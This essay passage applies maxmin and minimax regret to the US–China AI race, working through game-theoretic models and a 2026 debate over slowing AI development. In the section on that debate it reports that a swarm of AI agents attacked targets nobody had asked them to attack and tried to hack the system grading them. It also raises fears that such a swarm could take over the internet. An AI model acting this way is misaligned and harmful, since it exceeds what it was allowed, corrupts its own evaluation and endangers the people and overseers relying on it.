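A government that compared the options two at a time could end up choosing any of them, depending on the order. If it compared racing with settling first, then compared the winner with sabotage, it would choose sabotage. If it started with racing and sabotage, it would end up settling, and if it started with settling and sabotage, it would end up racing. Considering all three at once avoids the cycle, but the choice then depends on whoever decided which options to include.

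### Replies to the objection

Some theorists accept that the decision depends on the menu and try to state exactly when the menu can affect it. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, derives minimax regret from axioms that include two weaker forms of independence. Under both, adding a new option cannot change the decision unless the chooser takes that option. One applies when no option's payoff varies between scenarios. The other applies when, in each scenario, some existing option does at least as well as the new one.

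Because of the second condition, a ban worth 60 or less in C could not have moved the country from racing to settling. An analyst needs to check only the options that would set a new best payoff in some scenario. But an option with one exaggerated payoff could still change the decision, and a lobbyist would probably propose one.

Stoye also identifies ambiguity with failures of full independence. On this view, a country that switches its choice when a ban becomes an option shows that it has no settled probabilities. This fits Anderson and Zachary's result about weighted sums. However, it only explains the switch and doesn't give the country a reason to approve of it.

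Takashi Hayashi's 2008 paper *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* gives a possible reason. It models a chooser who anticipates regret and so cares about missed opportunities, which depend on what options were available. A government may care about them too, even if its regret is only a calculated shortfall. If it raced and lost control of AI, an inquiry would ask what else it could have done, and a ban it had turned down would count against it. This reason applies to a government that wants to be able to justify itself afterwards, but it is less convincing for one that cares only about what happens to its people, since having rejected a ban does not make the disaster any worse for them.

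Amartya Sen gave a different defense of letting choices depend on the menu. A polite guest may leave the last apple in a basket but take one if there are two, because taking an apple then no longer means taking the last one. Similarly, a serious proposal for a ban might show that the rival is willing to cooperate, which would make a settlement more attractive. But an analyst should then raise the payoff from settling, which could change the decision under any rule. In the tables above, the country switched even though the payoffs stayed the same.

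Anderson and Zachary suggest median regret as a remedy. The planner compares each option's payoff in each scenario with the median payoff instead of the best, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. One extreme payoff has little effect on a median, so their method of making a chosen option win no longer works.

Median regret also has a weakness on short menus. In the original table, racing falls at most 30 below the median and settling at most 40, so the country races. Suppose we add a weaker settlement worth 21 in A, 20 in B and 50 in C. It is not the best option in any scenario, so under ordinary minimax regret the country still races. But the medians become 21, 50 and 50, and the largest shortfalls are 50 for racing, 1 for settling and 30 for the weaker settlement, so under median regret the country now settles. Someone who could not exaggerate a payoff without being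 caught could still change the result by adding a mediocre option. Stoye's second condition rules this out. Median regret might work better for a planner with dozens of projects than for a government with three or four broad strategies.

### Who decides what is feasible

The most natural reply is to exclude impossible options. If nobody could enforce a ban, the country did not give up 90 by racing, and the ban should not affect its decision. This works well when people agree about what is possible, as they usually can about whether a butcher has geese, but they disagree about which options are possible for AI.

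A ban would need the support of every country able to build the technology. A verified slowdown would need inspectors who could find hidden computing power, and people who agree on the aim can disagree about whether that is practical. Sabotage raises similar doubts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. For that to work, a state would have to notice the attempt in time, reach the right machines and avoid a wider war.

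Each of these disputes can determine the choice under minimax regret. The table below combines the options from this section, with two values for the utility of settling in A.

| Menu | Choice if settling pays 20 in A | Choice if settling pays 45 in A |
|---|---|---|
| Race, settle | Race | Settle |
| Race, settle, ban | Settle | Settle |
| Race, settle, sabotage | Race | Race |
| All four | Race | Settle |

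Under maxmin the country settles in all eight cases. It never chooses the ban or sabotage under either rule, so an official who wanted to race could argue for including sabotage without having to defend it as a policy. One who wanted a settlement could do the same with a ban. Each would also have a reason to exaggerate the option's best result, because its bad results elsewhere don't affect the regret of racing or settling. For example, when settling is worth 45 in A, sabotage has to be worth more than 105 there to make the country race.

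The analyst could try to avoid the argument by listing only actions that the country controls. The country cannot impose a ban on its rival, but it can propose one and fall back on a settlement if the rival refuses. The rival's answer then becomes part of the scenario. Suppose the analyst splits C into a version in which the rival accepts, where the proposal is worth 90, and one in which it refuses, where the proposal is worth 60, and assumes that the rival refuses in A and B. Racing has a largest regret of 90 and proposing the ban has a largest regret of 80, so a country that would otherwise have raced proposes the ban. It would do so even if the rival were very unlikely to accept, because minimax regret ignores how likely each scenario is. The disagreement is now about which scenarios to list instead of which options to list.

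Sabotage is also hard to classify because the rival may be able to use it too. Having the option raises the country's best payoff in A and makes settling look worse. But the threat of sabotage by the rival lowers the payoff from racing in A, and in the original table the country settles once that payoff falls below 80. An analyst who included only the first effect would tilt the calculation towards racing.

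A country can at least check whether the dispute over feasibility matters by repeating the calculation for every menu that someone seriously defends. With the payoffs used here, it races on all four menus if settling has a payoff below 10 in A, and it settles on all four if that payoff is above 60. Between those values the choice depends on the menu, so the country would have to decide which options were feasible before it could use minimax regret to decide whether to race.

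## A published model of two countries choosing to race or pause

Roussel and colleagues ask whether a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant tasks, could be in a country's own interest. They derive payoffs from a few assumptions about how a race works, rather than using illustrative payoffs as the racing table did. They also treat the rival as a second player with its own choice, whereas each scenario in the table stipulated what the rival would do.

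### How the model works

Two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that pauses puts safety first but can still build superintelligence, and even if both pause, one of them wins. This is odd for a model of a moratorium, since a real one would presumably produce no winner while it lasted.

Four quantities determine the payoffs:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. At parity it is 0.
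- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both countries, whichever of them built it. If *C* is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how little anyone knows about what building superintelligence requires.

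The winner's system is certain to be safe if the winner paused, but there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it raced. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38 and 51.4 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But the surveys concern the overall chance of disaster, while the model's figure should be the risk that racing adds.

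When both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half at parity. When only one races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^(0.15/σ). With σ at 0.2 that factor is about 2.1, so at parity a country that races against a pausing rival wins 68 percent of the time. Write *s* for a country's safety level, 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. The expected payoff of country *i* against country *j* is

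P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

Roussel and colleagues then look for Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither country would gain by switching alone. They find four kinds of situation:

| Name | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both countries race, and this is the only equilibrium |
| Trust | Both pausing and both racing are equilibria, and both countries prefer the pause |
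| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |
| Safe Harmony | Both countries pause, and this is the only equilibrium |

If the two countries are equally capable, *W* is 1, and σ is 0.2, the formulas give Preemption when *C* is below about 0.76, Trust when it is between about 0.76 and 2.16, and Safe Harmony when it is higher. Subversion does not occur in this case because it requires a capability gap.

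Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium becomes rational once countries fear losing control enough, and they argue that this fear is growing. Their evidence includes open letters, government safety institutes and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. This shows rising concern, but not whether a government would put *C* at 0.5 or at 5, and the result depends on that value.

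### Maxmin and minimax regret in the model

Roussel and colleagues use expected utility and equilibrium, and apply neither maxmin nor minimax regret. Both rules are easy to apply to their formula, however, if the rival's move is treated as the scenario. With *C* at 2 and the other values as above, a country faces this table:

| Option | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival races | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
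|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.008 |
| Race | 0.37 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.126 |

The country pauses under minimax regret and races under maxmin. Maxmin favors racing only because racing gives the country 0.008 more than pausing when the rival races. If both countries use maxmin, both race and get 0.125 each, whereas they would get 0.50 each if both paused.

Both rules select racing when *C* is below 0.76 and pausing when it is above 2.16, because in each case that choice is better whatever the rival does. They disagree only in part of the Trust range, between about 1.21 and 2.16, where minimax regret selects pausing and maxmin selects racing.

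The thresholds move a great deal with the other assumptions. These are the values at parity for the three combinations of *W* and σ that Roussel and colleagues plot:

| *W* | σ | Mutual pause becomes an equilibrium | Minimax regret switches to pausing | Maxmin switches to pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 2.92 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.74 | 5.91 |

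Halving the uncertainty quadruples the maxmin threshold. When countries know more about what the technology requires, cutting corners gives a larger advantage, and a country that pauses while its rival races is less likely to win.

In the three-scenario example, maxmin favoured settling and minimax regret favoured racing. In this model, maxmin favours racing and minimax regret favours pausing, because the worst outcomes and the largest regret arise in different situations than they did in that example. There, racing had its worst result in a scenario where settling would have prevented the loss of control, and the largest regret came from giving up a decisive lead. Here, both options have their worst result when the rival races. Pausing then only reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 15 percent to about 10 percent, because the rival may still win, and the country gives up part of its own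 chance of winning. The largest regret comes from racing against a rival that would have paused. Neither rule is therefore inherently more favourable to racing.

With two options, minimax regret again gives the same answer as assuming a 50 percent chance that the rival races. At *C* = 2, a country that could estimate this probability would pause unless it thought the rival was at least 94 percent likely to race.

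The table treats the rival's move as the country's only unknown, because every cell already averages over the 15 percent risk and the chances of winning. If an analyst made catastrophe a separate scenario, both options would have a worst payoff of −2, and maxmin would rank them equally.

### Other models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams choose how much safety to trade for speed, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

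Their most surprising result was that information increases the danger. With two teams at full enmity, and capability and safety mattering about equally, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability and 67 percent if everyone knows them all. But their model assumes that a disaster can never be worse than the worst defeat. This assumption corresponds to *C* = 0 in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where both rules select racing at parity, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2.

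Later models differ mainly in how much weight they give a shared catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. A country's utility is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This utility doesn't include catastrophe, so slowing down can only lower it, and both minimax regret and maxmin utility would select racing.

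Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is instead a trust dilemma, with the same structure as the Trust case above. They reason that if superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify a race, then rivals would have grounds to attack before it was finished, losing control of it would be disastrous, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. A country would therefore hold back if it believed its rival would too.

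Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Their text implies that a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0, though their printed table swaps these two values. Under maxmin, a country defects because its worst payoff is then 1 instead of 0. Under minimax regret, it cooperates because cooperating can fall short of the best available payoff by at most 1, while defecting can fall short by 8. They stress that verification need not be perfect when mutual restraint is worth so much more than a race. In their example, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the rival's probability of cooperating is above one-ninth.

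Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma can depend on the payoffs and the chances of coming first. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each either accelerate or keep to a baseline pace. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). When *c* is above that threshold, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, as is mutual acceleration.

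Under minimax regret, the threshold for restraint is exactly twice that cost. Under maxmin, the country accelerates however large *c* is, because once the rival accelerates, the country bears the full cost either way and holding back only lowers its chance of coming first.

The same thing happens in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post with a simpler model. The model assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that whoever builds superintelligence has some chance of dooming everyone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once that chance exceeds 10 percent. The post uses this result to answer a claim that deterrence would require a probability of doom well above 50 percent.

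*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a game in which disaster strikes only developers who skip safety. Two safe developers get 59 each, while a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. An unsafe developer's payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by 121.6 against a safe rival, or by 68 against an unsafe one.

Applying both rules to these games gives the following thresholds. The row for Abraham and colleagues uses assumed values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.3 for *x*.

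| Model | Quantity that must be high enough | Mutual restraint is an equilibrium | Minimax regret selects restraint | Maxmin selects restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | Cost of catastrophe, relative to a safe win | 0.76 | 1.21 | 2.16 |
| Abraham and colleagues | Shared cost of acceleration | 16 | 32 | Never |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Probability of doom | 10% | 18% | Never |
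| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | Probability of disaster | 52% | 66% | 92% |

The order is the same in every row. Maxmin selects restraint only if restraint still protects the country when the rival races. It does so in the first model, where a country that pauses might still win, and in the last, where a safe developer escapes the disaster.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) provides some independent support for the middle threshold. It simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the prize is close and large, safe development takes over if the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is now the speed gained by skipping safety. At a speed of 1.5, that is 78 percent. The threshold comes from risk dominance, which selects the choice that does better against a rival equally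 likely to do either. For two symmetric players with two options each, minimax regret selects the same choice whenever both outcomes are equilibria. A country using minimax regret would therefore make the choice that Han and colleagues expect imitation to produce. At that speed, if the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, the population settles on unsafe development even though everyone would be better off developing safely.

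### A rival is not nature

All these calculations assume that the country's choice doesn't influence the rival's move, but a rival has its own payoffs and may respond to what the country does. Renou and Schlag (2008), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, also treat opponents' actions as the scenarios, and they warn that the axioms behind minimax regret make sense only if the scenarios are unrelated to one another. The earlier condition that the choice must not affect how likely each scenario is also fails when the two countries can watch each other's data centres.

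Suppose the rival sees the country's choice before making its own. At parity, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2, a rival with the same payoffs will answer a pause with a pause whenever *C* is above 0.76, so a country that pauses openly gets 0.50. Under minimax regret, the country still races until *C* reaches 1.21, which leaves it with 0.275 at *C* = 1. Under maxmin, it makes the same mistake until *C* reaches 2.16, and the loss is larger because mutual racing is worth only 0.125 at *C* = 2.

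A rival may be predictable even if it cannot see the country's move. Suppose the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, enough to win 73 percent of the time if both countries make the same choice, and *C* is 1.8. The frontrunner then does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does. A laggard who works this out should pause too, which gives it a payoff of 0.269 instead of 0.254. But both rules also take into account the possibility that the frontrunner races, which it has no reason to do. As a result, the laggard races until *C* reaches about 2.09 under minimax regret and 3.63 under maxmin. At *C* = 1.8, racing lowers the laggard's own payoff only slightly, but it creates a more than 6 percent chance of catastrophe and cuts the frontrunner's payoff from 0.73 to 0.44.

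The rival may also respond to racing with the preventive sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. The payoff of 0.37 from racing against a pausing rival would then be too high, because a rival that has paused its own AI development could still sabotage the other country's. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium of the single-round game, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

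A country that assigns a probability to its rival's move can still choose badly if it treats that probability as fixed, because its own choice may change it. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Chinese domination and loss of control are equally bad, building is less risky. But if an American pause with inspections reduced the chance of China building one to 5 percent, pausing would be less risky.

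Real opponents often fail to play an equilibrium, so the objection does not show that a country should assume one. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) discusses a game in which an airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage, and each claims between $2 and $100 for it. The airline pays both travellers the lower claim, but takes $2 from the higher claimant and gives it to the lower. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. When members of the Game Theory Society played, only 3 of the 45 who submitted a single number chose $2, and those three did worst. The best claim was $97, which earned an average of $85.09.

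Halpern and Pass reach $97 by using minimax regret twice. They first keep every claim with the smallest possible maximum regret, which leaves $96 to $100, and then apply the rule again, assuming both players choose from that range. The second round lets a player take some account of how the other reasons. It would not help the laggard, because the first round eliminates the laggard's option to pause before it can infer that the frontrunner will pause.

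A country can instead limit which of the rival's possible actions it considers. Renou and Schlag let a player assume that opponents will follow the expected course with some probability and might do anything otherwise. Under this assumption, even maxmin can favour a pause. At parity and *C* = 2, a country using maxmin would pause if it were at least 6 percent sure that the rival would pause and assumed nothing about the other 94 percent. A country under deep uncertainty may find 6 percent easier to defend than a full forecast.

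The rival's response matters more when the choice is repeated. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose again each round until one develops AGI. Each can hold to the baseline until the other accelerates, then accelerate permanently. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely in any given round and restraint brings better results in the meantime. If AGI could arrive in the next round, the threat is weak, because there may be no later round to carry it out in.

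*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) has a more direct remedy. The chooser is uncertain about the rival's type, meaning what the rival wants, and calculates regret over the possible types while each type still acts on a strategy. Applied to the race at *C* = 1, with moves that both sides can see, the columns might be three kinds of rival:

| Option | Rival races regardless | Rival pauses regardless | Rival copies the country | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
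|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.219 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.219 | 0.056 |
| Race | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.225 |

Under minimax regret, the country pauses only because the third type is included. Without that type, it would race, because its largest regret from racing would be only 0.025. Under maxmin, the country races either way, because the worst payoff from pausing still comes from facing the rival that races regardless.

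## The 2026 argument that the United States cannot slow down

A public dispute over whether to race or slow down began in the United States in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called on AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack into the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

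He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Development would continue, but more slowly.

Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. President Trump dismissed the companies' concerns as "a hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

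### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei proposes that American companies slow down, but only by as much as their lead over China allows. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes his warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the Americans slow down more than that. Amodei expected those projects to risk losing control of their AI. If they kept control, he thought, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

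Suppose only the order of finish matters, so a small lead is as good as a large one. A country that slows down but stays ahead then loses nothing in scenario A, where a lead is decisive, and reduces the damage in scenario C, where racing ends in loss of control. Pacing like this would dominate racing, but a country may not know how long its lead is. The table below adds pacing to the original example and splits scenario A in two. The new payoffs are also illustrative.

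| Option | A, lead long enough | A, lead too short | B | C | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Pace | 100 | 20 | 55 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Settle | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

A country that knew its lead was long enough could ignore the second column. Pacing would then have a worst payoff of 30 and a largest regret of 30, and the country would choose it under both rules. If the country knew its lead was too short, settling would dominate pacing. If it does not know, it races under minimax regret, while pacing and settling tie under maxmin. Pacing becomes the minimax regret choice again if its payoff in the second column rises above 40. That might happen if the country could see China catching up while there was still time to speed up again.

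Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is shorter than that, the United States cannot gain the time alone without breaking his own limit, so he also wanted to lengthen the lead. According to Shultz, he recommended ending sales to China of AI chips and the equipment to make them, tightening security at AI companies, and cracking down on unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model).

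### The arguments against slowing

None of the politicians and commentators who replied mentioned maxmin or minimax regret, but their arguments differ in structure, and each fits a different decision rule.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium the day after the essay appeared. "China will overlap us," he told CNN, as *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) reports. Two days later he told reporters that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium, with serious consequences for national security. He also said that companies could slow themselves down if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). These two statements are hard to reconcile, because a voluntary slowdown by every leading American company would reduce the country's lead as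 much as a compulsory one of the same length.

If racing were better whatever China did, it would dominate slowing, and the United States would need neither minimax regret nor maxmin utility to decide. Johnson's argument covers only the case in which China keeps going. He did not argue that the United States should also race if China holds back, which dominance requires. He said that Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, needed to "make commitments to one another".

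Trump's position comes closer to dominance. He said that robots were not going to take over the world, which rules out scenario C. His claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" rules out scenario B, where no lead is decisive. Racing is better in the remaining scenario, A. The reasoning is valid and a different decision rule would not change the result, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute what Trump believes about AI.

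Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on the worst outcome. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and that there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Amodei's essay cited this view with approval. After it appeared, Bessent said that AI labs should be accountable for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead, according to a Reuters report relayed by Qi (2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

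This fits maxmin if Chinese dominance is the worst thing that can happen and racing prevents it. Suppose domination is worth −10 and loss of control is worth 0, so that a country using maxmin races in the original example. If China might win even when the country races, both options have a worst payoff of −10, and maxmin no longer favours racing. The worst-outcome argument therefore requires that racing reliably keeps China from winning, which is a much stronger claim than that it improves the odds. Bessent may only have meant that the danger is both large and likely, which would be an ordinary argument about expected results.

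Marc Thiessen (2026) gave the most developed argument in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a *Washington Post* column that relies on Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. Thiessen compares AI with Cold War missiles. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have closed the gap by building more. With AI, the leader's systems help to build better systems, so the country that falls behind has worse tools for catching up. Brose concludes that a lost lead can be "never recoverable", and that the United States must be as careful as possible but cannot slow down.

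If Brose is comparing the result of slowing with what the country would have had by racing, he is making a regret argument, and permanence makes the regret larger. But minimax regret also counts what the country would lose by racing if racing ended in loss of control, and that loss might be permanent too. Brose gives a reason to think the loss from slowing is large, but minimax regret favors racing only if that loss is larger than the loss from racing, which he doesn't show. If he means only that being permanently behind would be terrible, his argument is the same as the worst-outcome argument.

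### The same argument in China

Chinese writers have made a similar case for their own country. In July 2026 Huang Ping, an assistant dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, called AI competition with the United States a "knockout game" and warned that China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security (Zhou, 2026, *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*). He wanted China to back open-source AI against expensive American models, and to move basic research from bureaucratic state universities to leading technology companies.

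The loser of a knockout game has no later round, so Huang's phrase implies a lead as permanent as the one Brose describes. If both governments accepted the argument, each would race for fear of the other and see the other's racing as proof that it had been right. But Huang is one academic arguing for research reform, and his article is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do if the United States slowed down. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, both guests, Kyle Chan and David Edelman, doubted that "race" was the right description. Edelman did think that China had a political and economic imperative that revolved around a race, but he said that in the United States the word served more to justify policies after the fact.

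Chinese criticism of the American debate was mostly about motives. Qi, writing in the state newspaper *Global Times*, interviewed experts who thought Amodei and his opponents both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that leading companies always want everyone else to slow down, and predicted that none would really do so. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said that Americans assume other countries will treat them as they would treat others.

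Some Americans were also suspicious. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the proposal looked like regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. He told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked to slow it down. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but the suspicion is a reason to have outsiders check what the companies do, which was Amodei's first step.

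The Chinese critics have a stronger point about the terms. Amodei's plan would have China accept a slower race while the United States tried to widen its lead through export controls. To China, an agreement that guaranteed second place might be worth little more than losing. In the earlier example, losing to a dominant rival was worth 20, and a country using minimax regret would accept a certain settlement only if it was worth more than 50. The export controls that give the United States time to slow down on its own could therefore make it harder to persuade China to slow down too. A defender of the plan could reply that a larger American lead gives China more reason to bargain, since its prospects in a race would be worse. But worse prospects could also lead China to act before the gap grew.

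### Whether a lead would be decisive

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds a gap in the argument that having the best model lets a country dominate another. Different countries may lead in cyberattack, robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in ordinary institutions. AI-driven drones also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines. A lead matters militarily only if it holds up outside benchmarks, overcomes the other side's countermeasures and lasts long enough to use.

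Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise doubt that winning would allow a country to dominate the losers completely. But thinking scenario B more likely does not change the choice under minimax regret. To change it, critics would have to show that a decisive lead is impossible, or that losing to a country with such a lead would be less bad than racers think. Bauschard's questions support the second claim better than the first. If a country that is behind in AI models could still defend itself with its industry and its allies, the payoff from settling in scenario A might exceed 40, the point at which the original choice switches to settling.

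Some people who most want to beat China also doubt that moving first is enough. An article in the Daily Caller (2025) argues that China copies American technology and then wins by producing it cheaply on a large scale. It recommends defending the American market instead of relying on faster innovation.

### Whether a lead would last

Recent experience seems to count against Brose. Qi reports that the 2026 Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found a 2.7 percent performance gap between the best American and Chinese models. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that was quickly catching up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*. A gap in test scores can't be converted into a lead in months or military power, but Chinese companies have clearly been able to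 catch up.

Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that catching up was easier when people did most of the research and rivals could learn from released models. According to Amodei, the sharp acceleration began only around the summer of 2026. If companies keep their best systems internal and use them to build better ones, rivals will have less to copy, and the record from earlier years will be a poor guide to how well they can catch up.

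In a simple model, two countries improve along the same path, each using only its own AI, and one is *L* months ahead. The second country reaches every level of capability *L* months after the first, however fast progress becomes. If the leader pauses for *d* months, it permanently loses those months, as Brose says, but only those months, so its lead falls to *L* − *d*. If *d* is smaller than *L*, the leader stays ahead, and the rival cannot catch up, for the same reason that the United States supposedly couldn't. Brose's premise therefore supports slowing down by less than the lead, provided the country knows how long the lead is and a smaller lead is still enough.

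Racers can make their case on the second condition. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Each month of lead is therefore worth more as progress accelerates. With monthly doubling, a country that spent three of its six months on safety would have only 8 times its rival's capability instead of 64. Whether that difference matters depends on how large an advantage must be to be decisive, which nobody has measured.

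### Whether the leader would control its AI

Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that AI will escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government builds them. The problem is worse for Thiessen, who argues that self-improving AI makes the lead permanent, because self-improving AI is also Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down.

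Scenario A assumes that the winner controls its AI. Suppose instead that the winner loses control with probability *q*, and that this is worth 0, as in scenario C. Racing in A is then worth 100(1 − *q*) on average. What settling is worth there depends on the rival, which now builds the decisive system and may lose control of it too:

| Rival's chance of losing control in A | Payoff from settling in A | Country settles under minimax regret if its own chance is above |
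|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Same as the country's own | 20(1 − *q*) | 25% |
| 100% | 0 | 40% |

The last two rows contain the strongest argument for racing. Slowing down doesn't remove the danger if a rival builds the same technology, and the rival may be less careful. Amodei believes that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies avoid. If he is right, an American government could reasonably race even when it saw a substantial chance of disaster. A country in the lead could also race now and slow down just before the most dangerous systems arrive, an option it would not have if it had already fallen behind.

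But there is little evidence that American companies would be much more careful. Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control. He also notes that OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. The plan to slow down later depends on recognising the right moment, and Amodei thinks that moment has come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

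A large lead might also provoke the rival. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects if it thought US companies were close to artificial general intelligence. Such a war was one of the changes that switched the original choice from racing to settling.

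### Talks with China and limits on speed

The strongest argument for racing assumes that China will not slow down. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that an American slowdown has to come with reciprocal Chinese restraint. Amodei's position is similar. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In December, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026), he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

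The two governments have so far agreed to much less. In early October, Bessent said the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI emergencies (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). By November, the two governments had set up a dialogue on what American officials call "super intelligence". It covers serious incidents and methods for testing models before release, but includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

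Bessent also stressed the importance of human judgement, but warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

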